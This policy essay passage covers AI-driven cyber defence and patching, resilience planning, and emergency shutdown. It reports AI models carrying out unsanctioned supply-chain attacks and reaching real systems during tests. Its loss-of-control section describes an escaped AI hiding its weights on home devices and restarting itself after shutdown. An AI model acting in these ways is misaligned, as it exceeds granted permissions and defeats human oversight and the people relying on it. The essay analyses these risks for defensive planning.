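The general idea predates today's AI. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development. He argued that people may be unable to stop a dangerous technology from arriving but can often change the order in which technologies arrive, so they should speed up the protective ones and delay the harmful ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built on the first part of this advice in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines, clean air and secure software. He prefers defences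 that work without a central authority deciding who is dangerous. Air filters, for example, protect people regardless of who governs them, unlike surveillance networks, which depend on their operators behaving well.

Many AI capabilities aren't clearly offensive or defensive. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that skill at detecting software flaws helps both attackers and security companies, and that it is hard to tell who gains more. Giving defenders a tool that detects flaws works if they get it before attackers do, it finds the flaws attackers would find, and defenders can repair those flaws in time.

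A simple model, loosely based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), shows how much defense depends on repair. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently have a chance p of finding any given flaw. If defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find, attackers are left with an average of 100 × p × (1 − p × r) usable flaws.

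| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

Better tools help attackers at first and defenders later if defenders repair everything they find, but every improvement helps attackers if defenders repair only half. This is a little pessimistic because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, and two sides using the same AI model would tend to find the same ones.

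### From a found flaw to a safe computer

Suppose an AI model reads the code of a program that hospitals use to exchange scans and flags a line where an oversized file could overwrite the computer's memory. A security expert has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. The expert then reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write a patch and test that it doesn't break anything else. Once the patch is released, every hospital has to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, which they can find by comparing the old code with the new.

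Project Glasswing has produced the best public figures on these steps. Anthropic began it in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to selected organizations that maintain important software, an arrangement that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a differential access program. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for serious flaws in the open-source projects as of 22 May:

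| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| The model rated the flaw serious | 6,202 |
| Experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| Experts found it was real | 1,587 |
| Experts agreed it was serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected more patches soon, since most reports were still within the usual 90 days maintainers get before publication.

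Few of the flaws had been fixed by early September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, still only 1.6% of the findings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%, so the backlog is less alarming than the count suggests.

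Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. But the 247 withdrawn and duplicate findings are 9% of the ledger, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure, though maintainers may yet reject more. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier makes the stronger complaint that outsiders have to take the company's word for too much. Anthropic has good reason to hide the details of unpatched flaws, but no good reason to publish two different totals for the patched ones.

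Companies repair their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says business customers using a less capable, publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched over a thousand in a single month that autumn. Repair can therefore be much faster where someone has the staff and authority to do it. But GC3's *When AI leaves the lab* notes that "finding isn't the same as fixing," and the results of a British government pilot that used AI to search public code still had to join the ordinary queue for review and patching.

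Installation can take longer than all the earlier steps. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack used the same flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which had unpatched computers. Hospitals have some reason to be slow, because an update can stop a scanner from working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A rule to install every patch within hours would reduce attacks but make such failures more likely, unless organizations first tried each patch on a few machines.

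### How much the special model added

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations rose to 262% above its 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

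The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview gave them five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was low severity. This suggests that defenders don't need the newest model to start. The short list of findings is also what success should look like, because a better tool finds little in code that its owners have thoroughly searched and repaired.

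AI that can write exploits helps defenders because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which saves experts the time of confirming it. But writing exploits is also the part of an attack that used to require rare expertise, so defenders benefit most if they finish their repairs before the skill spreads.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose defenders get a new AI tool six months before attackers get an equivalent one (all numbers here are invented). The tool finds 1,000 serious flaws a month, maintainers promptly patch 600 of them, and users take 30 days to install each patch. By the time attackers get their tool, defenders know of 6,000 flaws, but 3,000 are still open because maintainers haven't patched 2,400 of them and users haven't installed the last month's 600 patches.

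| Change | Flaws still open after six months |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3,000 |
| Users install patches in 3 days | 2,460 |
| Maintainers patch 90% | 1,500 |
| Both improvements | 690 |
| The tool finds 2,000 flaws a month, but maintainers still patch only 600 | 9,000 |

Faster installation helps little when most open flaws have no patch. Once maintainers patch 90%, slow installation accounts for 900 of the remaining 1,500 open flaws. The flaws in the last row existed before the search, but attackers with the same tool can now find them too.

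If the search for flaws ended after six months and attackers were delayed by another four, maintainers could clear the backlog of 2,400 at their old pace, leaving only 600 patches to install. Delaying a model's release can give defenders those extra months. The best warning that a defensive programme is failing is a growing number of known flaws without an installed patch, even if its organizers report record discoveries.

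### What attackers could soon have

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved a much harder range in the following months. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard security practices, and the range's builders didn't plant a way in.

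| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI had spent five months preparing the network and expected it to last much longer.

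Automated controls were running on the range, but no security team was watching for intruders or trying to remove them, so the result can't show whether the models would escape notice in a real company. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave them more internal access than AISI intended, though no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. These limits weaken the result as a forecast of real break-ins, but it is still good evidence that following standard practice no longer guarantees a network is free of weaknesses that a cheap AI attacker could find.

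Criminals can't easily use these models without safeguards today, but they can download open models. In tests that AISI published earlier in 2026, leading open models performed on hacking tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds for the abilities GPT-6.2 Astra showed in November, an open model could match them between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless expects similar capability in open models by 2027, according to *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026). The NCSC advises organizations to patch within hours, disconnect systems that don't need the internet and retire old ones that nobody can maintain.

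Attackers have begun using AI without waiting for frontier abilities. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and officials had seen no matching rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) says in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, cheap open models and software designed for testing defences. Installing existing patches would have protected organizations from many of these attacks.

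Defenders can use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a trial version of their research platform for security problems. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The work went quickly because AISI owned the system, understood the findings and could change the settings.

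### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification can show that software has no flaws of a particular kind, which searching for flaws cannot do. A programmer states a property the software must have, such as never writing outside its own memory, and then writes a mathematical proof that the code has it. A small, separate program checks every step of the proof.

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. For some of them, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

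If a proof shows that a memory error cannot occur, attackers won't find one even with stronger tools. But each proof covers only what it states. In one of Anthropic's examples, a proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, and proofs about code can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Projects also have to redo some of the proof work whenever they change the code, so proofs suit small, stable components that thousands of other programs depend on.

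### Why biological defence is slower

A survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues suggested that keeping model weights private and screening DNA orders could together remove most of the epidemic risk that AI adds. Screening is the closest biological equivalent to a software patch. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. But in a test that MIT researchers published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

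Screening software can improve quickly once somebody finds a gap. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI-designed variants of toxins could get past it. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. But a fix helps only if suppliers use it, and a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't.

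Other defences start once a pathogen is spreading. Laboratories can sequence genetic material in sewage to look for any that is increasing rapidly. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means acting when there are an eighth as many infections. Filters and certain ultraviolet lamps remove or kill germs in the air of offices and schools. In a 2022 experiment, far-ultraviolet lamps cut the live bacteria in the air of a room-sized chamber by about 98%. Such equipment works on unidentified pathogens and gives an attacker no useful information.

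Vaccines show most clearly why AI speeds up biological defence less than software repair. Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Regulators approved the first fully tested vaccine of the same type, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Even an AI that designed a vaccine in a minute would have saved only a few days out of nearly eleven months. The rest of the time went on manufacturing and on trials, which have to wait for people's bodies to respond. To reach the international goal of a vaccine within 100 days, governments need factories and trial sites ready before an outbreak.

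The other difference is that people can't remove a weakness in the human body the way they can patch software. Once every hospital has installed a patch, a description of the flaw is harmless. But a researcher who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous has found a weakness that may remain in billions of people for years, so a biological version of Glasswing that searched for the worst possible pathogens could help attackers more than defenders. Giving defenders priority in biology therefore mostly means paying in advance for clean air, detection, screening and vaccine capacity. A landlord who installs air cleaning pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, which is one reason to expect too little of it without public money or building rules.

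### Secrecy and disclosure in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are hard to solve. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their research had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

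There is a good case for some secrecy about new attacks, because replacing a weak cryptographic method takes far longer than patching a program. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. The US standards agency NIST set the end of 2030 as its deadline for retiring it. A full description of a new attack could therefore help criminals for years. Governments can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, and replacing the method later won't protect those messages.

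But secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Banks and phone makers are also unlikely to begin an expensive replacement unless someone tells them it is needed.

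The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. For example, it found the Windows flaw behind WannaCry, built a tool to exploit it, and reportedly told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. If the NSA controls who may study new weaknesses, it can choose to leave a useful one unfixed.

A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone quickly which methods to stop using, but show the attack only to the people who need it to design and test replacements. Naming a weak method still gives attackers a hint, so this compromise suits a weakness that takes years to exploit better than one a criminal could use next week. The Microsoft-led biology team did something similar by restricting access to its most sensitive data. Any secrecy order should have an expiry date and a reviewer outside the spy agencies.

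### How far defence carries to other pathways

Stronger computer security helps against a misaligned AI just as it does against a criminal. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as exposed passwords. Ordinary precautions by the owners of those systems might have stopped them. Air cleaning and vaccines would also help against an engineered virus, whether a person or an AI released it. These defences do little against an AI that already has lawful access. In that case, limits on its authority matter more.

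Repairing widely used open-source code can also make war slightly less likely, because it protects Chinese hospitals as well as American ones and gives both governments less reason to fear a surprise attack. A tool that only one side holds has the opposite effect. Chinese officials were already worried about Mythos, and they also have to consider how its owners could use unreported flaws.

Stronger defences could raise or lower the risk of a power grab. Secure communications help journalists and opposition parties organize, and hardened military systems are more difficult for plotters to hijack. But a government that monitors every network for intruders can also read what its critics write, and it can track protesters with cameras bought to detect attacks. Sewage monitoring is less dangerous, since a sample from a whole district doesn't identify anyone, though a sample from a single building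 might. Buterin's preference for defences that people can run themselves is a useful guide, because security software that a hospital runs on its own computers gives a ruler much less to misuse than a national system that inspects everyone's traffic.

The defending AI may be untrustworthy too. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that others will install. Mythos 5 had pursued one without permission in an incident during AISI's testing. An AI that writes patches for thousands of companies would be well placed to carry out such an attack, because the companies would willingly install its code.

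Machine-checked proofs reduce the need for trust, since the checker works the same way no matter who wrote the proof, but people still have to make sure it proves the right property. For other patches, a company can have one AI write the code, a different developer's AI review it, and a person approve its release. That approval takes time, which defenders already lack more than anything else. Companies could let AI install fixes without human approval on office laptops, where a bad patch does limited damage, and save their human reviewers for code that millions of other computers will copy.

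## Preparing society to absorb and recover from shocks

A water company that has patched every flaw it knows about can still lose its pumps to a new attack, a faulty AI agent or a storm. How many people suffer depends on whether staff can run the pumps by hand, how long the fuel lasts and whether anyone has practised a restart.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and the first harm leads to wider damage. Much of AI safety policy acts on the first two stages, for example by training models to refuse requests. Adaptation means reducing the damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

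They expect the early stages to become harder to control as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3 did.

Adaptation can work in three ways. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops it from causing the first harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, here a power grid:

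| Stage | What happens | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A company trains a model that is good at hacking | Leaving the ability out of the model |
| Spread | The group gets access to the model | Releasing the model in stages |
| Use | The group attacks the grid | Avoidance: international agreements to prosecute attackers, and early detection of intruders |
| First harm | The power goes off | Defence: AI that finds and repairs flaws, and networks for sharing warnings |
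| Wider damage | Patients die and businesses close | Remedy: backup power for hospitals, rehearsed repairs and compensation |

The gains from avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose terrorists attempt ten attacks a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success does $2 billion of damage (invented numbers), so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. If avoidance cuts the attempts to eight, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage, the expected loss falls to $400 million a year, although no single measure would cut it by more than half.

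Choosing these measures takes a cycle of assessing the risk, comparing responses, carrying some out and measuring the results. A grid company might learn from a developer's tests, or from an incident abroad, that AI models can now gain access to its controllers. It would compare the costs of isolating the controllers and buying backup equipment, make its choice, and hold a drill to time a restart. If the restart took 20 hours and the goal was 12, the next cycle would start with that eight-hour gap.

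Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to keep running this cycle. They worry that the cycle may be too slow, since governments took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. They offer their examples only to generate ideas and don't claim that any particular measure works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides resilience into resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to shocks. For the grid company, resisting means keeping attackers out or stopping them before they cause a blackout, so it covers both avoidance and defence. Hospital generators absorb the shock, and engineers recover from it by restarting the grid. Adapting means redesigning the network afterwards, which is much narrower than Bernardi and colleagues' use of the term. Bengio and colleagues suggest measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure,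 building tools to detect AI-generated content, and preparing institutions to respond to unfamiliar threats. They found that many such measures were at an early stage or had not been systematically evaluated.

### Six functions that have to continue

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to prepare for incidents nobody has foreseen. Planners can partly overcome this difficulty by starting from what people will need whatever the cause of the shock: food, water, power, payments, communication and a working government.

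| Function | A possible shared point of failure | An offline alternative | What to time in a drill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Control software that every region uses | Power stations that can start without the grid | Hours until hospitals and water pumps have electricity |
| Water | Pumps that need the grid | Generators, stored fuel and hand-operated valves | Hours until safe water reaches every district |
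| Food | One ordering system for many shops | Local stocks and standing orders on paper | Days until shops restock basic foods |
| Payments | A cloud provider that several banks use | Cash, and cards that work offline | Hours until people can buy food and medicine |
| Communication | Phone masts with a few hours of battery power | Broadcast radio and satellite phones | Hours until anyone can call an ambulance |
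| Government | One login system for all ministries | Printed contacts and deputies with legal authority | Hours until a lawful order reaches local officials |

Planners have to set a minimum for each function before they can tell whether a backup is good enough. If a city decides that every resident needs 15 litres of water a day and can manage for 24 hours without a delivery, the water company's backup would have to start supplying that amount within 24 hours.

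Shared points of failure are easy to miss because each organization sees only its own suppliers. In October 2025 a software fault in one group of Amazon data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, shops and the messaging service Signal for much of a day. A ministry that planned to use Signal if its Amazon-hosted email failed could have lost both.

AI adds circular dependencies. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, point out that electricity, transport and communications companies increasingly need AI, which itself needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. Engineers won't be able to follow a grid restart plan that calls for an AI model if the data centre running the model has no power. Pendleton and colleagues want operators to deal with these dependencies now, before AI becomes so embedded that reversing course is too expensive. Utilities began connecting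 their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the security consequences ever since.

Offline alternatives need equipment and practice. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the target date for letting shoppers buy essentials by card when networks are down, which requires shops and banks to change their systems beforehand. Staff need to stay able to run machinery by hand, which also limits an AI's authority.

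A drill should measure recovery by when people get the service back. A bank might restart its computers in two hours but take another ten to clear the backlog, so its customers couldn't make payments for twelve hours.

### Spain and Portugal without power

The blackout of 28 April 2025 tested most of these functions at once. At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, cutting power to more than 50 million people. Investigators traced the collapse to a cascade of rising voltages and found no sign of a cyberattack.

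Engineers restarted the Spanish grid using power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Portugal's transmission network was fully back after about 12 hours, and Spain's after about 15 and a half.

Some backups worked well during the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Hospitals ran on generators, people with cash could still buy food from shops that stayed open, and battery radios carried the news. Communication did worse as phone masts ran out of battery power. After five hours, the internet company Cloudflare measured traffic about 80% below the previous week's level in Spain and about 90% below it in Portugal. A plan that relied on phoning key staff in the sixth hour would have failed in many places. Rescuers had to help about 35,000 train passengers, and several people died, some of them from generator fumes.

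An AI-caused blackout could last much longer than the fifteen hours of the 2025 Iberian blackout, when most equipment was undamaged and the neighbouring grids were still running. An attacker might damage large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, and might hit France's grid as well. Fifteen hours is therefore too optimistic for cautious planning. A hospital with 24 hours of fuel would have managed in 2025 but might run out after a deliberate attack.

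### Surviving a deliberate shutdown

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that societies should prepare to withstand the emergency shutdown of their own infrastructure, because a government might have to cause a blackout to stop an AI system that has escaped human control.

The mildest responses affect at most one data centre. If the system has spread further, authorities might shut down groups of data centres, cut network connections and disable autonomous robots. The most extreme response is switching off power and industrial production over a wide area. Because this could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control over the world.

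The right procedure also depends on whether the AI is resisting. If many AI agents are accidentally pushing one another into increasingly dangerous behavior, automatic circuit breakers can separate them, much as stock exchanges pause trading in a crash. A system that deliberately evades control requires a planned series of increasingly harsh steps, with more senior officials authorizing each one.

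Stopping such a system may not be enough, because it could survive in hiding. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, an AI has scattered its weights across phones and home computers and left behind a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI when it finds reports that the shutdown is ending. Authorities might need to keep networks off until they had searched or replaced many devices, which would take far longer than restarting the Spanish grid.

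Preparation makes it easier to justify an early shutdown. Suppose an uncontained AI would kill five million people and a week-long power shutdown to stop it would kill 50,000 (these numbers are again invented). If the shutdown were certain to work, it would save lives on average whenever the chance that the threat was real exceeded 1%. Stocks of food, water and medicine that cut deaths from the shutdown to 5,000 would lower that threshold to 0.1%. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, both thresholds would double.

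Leaders shouldn't apply such a threshold mechanically. A government that shut down the country whenever the risk reached 0.1% would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000, and people would soon stop cooperating. The calculation is more useful for showing how much stockpiles are worth when the evidence is mixed. Gruetzemacher puts food among the first priorities because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though no state has acted on their findings. Medicines and power supplies also need work.

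He also suggests that good preparation could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, since the attempt would be less likely to succeed and governments would be more ready to respond. This depends on the AI weighing its chances and being averse to failure, so deterrence is a weaker reason to stockpile food than saving lives. The framework also largely omits how officials would detect and confirm an escape, which they would have to do before ordering any shutdown.

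### Measuring a country's resilience

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators for measuring how ready a country is for AI risks. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how much people rely on digital services. Coping capacity is what the country could use immediately after a shock, such as emergency medical stocks. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists.

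A trial of the framework on Australia used public data about cyber, chemical and biological risks. It pointed to gaps in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases of dangerous materials, and government cybersecurity. The trial gave no overall score because it had no standard for what counts as enough. It also left out loss of control because the definitions were considered still too undeveloped.

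*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents and tested it on 21 public Microsoft documents. Microsoft's disclosures were stronger where safety also helps sell products, as with security tools. They were weaker on emergency shutdown duties, compensation for people harmed by agents, and public reporting of incidents. The documents can't establish which measures Microsoft lacks or whether the ones it describes work.

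Both trials are demonstrations by researchers, and neither tested whether a better result predicts a faster recovery. Covid-19 gives reason for caution. The Australian trial drew on the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States and Britain first and second for preparedness, yet both had high Covid-19 death rates. A later study found that countries with higher scores tended to do better after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, so the index had some value. Still, a timed drill is better evidence than a document saying a plan exists.

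### Whether resilience is the most neglected defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They see alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, as only one of many defences society needs.

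Kapoor and Narayanan make a fuller case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is possible partly because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay access to a dangerous capability by a few months at most. A policy that relies on restrictions could collapse if someone finds a cheaper way to train models. Resilience spreads protection across many organizations, and much of that protection helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

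Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet. When malicious programs began to spread across networks, companies improved browsers, patched faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could bring down major websites. The comparison is weaker for biological attacks, because a society can't learn by trial and error from a pandemic that kills a large share of its people.

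They blame the neglect largely on politics. Building resilience requires legislators, agencies and local organizations to work together for years, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. The companies have little reason to build resilience themselves because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create.

There is decent evidence that resilience is neglected, but less evidence that it is the most neglected defence. According to a statement in Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, people discuss building and aligning AI in detail but say little about preparing society for it. Bengio and colleagues contrast the small known investments in resilience with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. That sum paid for building AI, so it can't show that resilience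 gets less than other safety work. Bernardi and colleagues cite a more useful figure from climate policy, where about 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. A similar breakdown of AI safety spending would properly test whether resilience is the most neglected defence.

### Shocks that nobody can absorb

Resilience can lower existential risk by stopping a smaller disaster from growing. After a war that killed a tenth of humanity, for example, whether society recovered or collapsed might depend on whether the survivors could grow food. Stockpiles, repair plans and other remedies would be useless, however, if an engineered disease killed everyone or an AI system took permanent control, although avoidance and defence might have helped earlier.

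An opponent that adapts can also attack the recovery itself. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 also flooded a call centre with fake calls, sabotaged equipment for operating switches remotely and interfered with backup power. The manual switches still worked, but a capable AI might watch the first recovery, learn which backup had made it possible and attack that next.

Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around by persuasion or hacking. Robots could have hardware that shuts them down unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown switch that no network can override, and require two people to restart the plant. These barriers would force an AI to use less certain methods, such as persuading the people who hold the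 keys.

This is a sensible aim but far from a finished defence. Experts would first have to identify how control could become impossible to regain, and Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organization could manage such a project. Many of the barriers would also do little unless most countries adopted them. They also don't help much if people hand over control gradually. A country that relies on AI for twenty years and loses the skills to run its own infrastructure may never suffer a shock that sets off its emergency plans.

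### Emergency powers and reduced caution

Resilience helps most against accidents and limited misuse, because these usually leave behind institutions that can recover. Faster grid repair is equally useful whether a faulty AI agent or a terrorist caused the outage, and biological defences such as clean air reduce the harm from an engineered outbreak. Resilience also helps somewhat against loss of control if people can shut down infrastructure and live through the consequences. It helps less against war, though a government that can keep water and power running after a cyberattack has less reason to retaliate within the hour. But a leader who thinks the country can survive a war might also be more willing to risk one.

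Preparing for shocks lowers the risk of power grabs less than the risk of other AI catastrophes, and some preparations could make power grabs easier. A government that has rehearsed shutting down every network to stop an escaped AI can use the same procedure against protesters. Egypt cut off most of its internet for five days during the 2011 uprising. Governments also tend to bring back emergency powers after they end. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree, with no end date, because of Covid-19. Parliament ended the arrangement in June, and the government declared another emergency in November.

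Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power. A law can help prevent this by ending emergency powers after a few days unless the legislature renews them, and drills can cover the return to normal government as well as the shutdown. Spreading resources out also helps, because a ruler gains very little from a hospital's generator or a household's supply of cash, and people can use both without permission.

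If preparation makes developers less cautious, the added risk could cancel its benefits on the other pathways. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that if a country is resilient to cyberattacks, developers might give less priority to the risk from a model with some hacking ability. That could be a reasonable use of limited safety staff. But if preparation halves the damage from each incident and looser safeguards double the number of incidents, the expected damage is unchanged. A model with looser safeguards could also harm countries that are less prepared.

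Protection doesn't always lead people to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers offset much of the benefit of safer cars by driving less carefully, but a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws found no significant evidence of this and concluded that the laws saved lives. Unlike drivers, who risk their own lives, however, an AI developer can leave most of the damage to others. Simons and colleagues mention a related objection, that talk of resilience shifts responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who live with it. Governments could limit both problems by not relaxing developers' safety duties just because the public is better prepared.

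## Slowing AI development and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Slowing AI can give societies more time to repair software, stockpile medicine and train staff. "Slowing AI" can mean slower progress at the frontier, where developers take longer to build more capable models; slower diffusion, where an existing capability takes longer to reach other developers and users; or slower adoption, where hospitals, armies and companies take longer to put AI to work.

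| Pathway | Slower frontier progress | Slower diffusion | Slower adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Gives safety researchers more time | Leaves fewer developers able to build a dangerous system | Leaves fewer machines and institutions for an AI to take over |
| Misuse | Delays new kinds of attack | Keeps existing abilities from attackers for longer | Hardly affects attackers, and may delay defenders |
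| Accidents | Allows more testing | Has little effect | Keeps untested systems out of important work |
| Great-power war | Eases the race if both sides slow down | May preserve one side's lead, which the other resents | Delays automated weapons |
| Power grab | Delays the tools a plotter needs | Can leave those tools with a few people | Keeps rulers dependent on human staff |

Slow adoption happens largely by itself. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, February 2026) suggested that many people who aren't worried about existential risk expect very capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. That delay would help a hospital that needs two years to approve a new system. It gives much less protection against AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory as soon as training ends. An article on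 the blog Noahpinion therefore treats automated AI research separately from the wider adoption of AI. It calls for the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research, and argues that good preparation might let AI spread more broadly than it does today.

### The adaptation buffer

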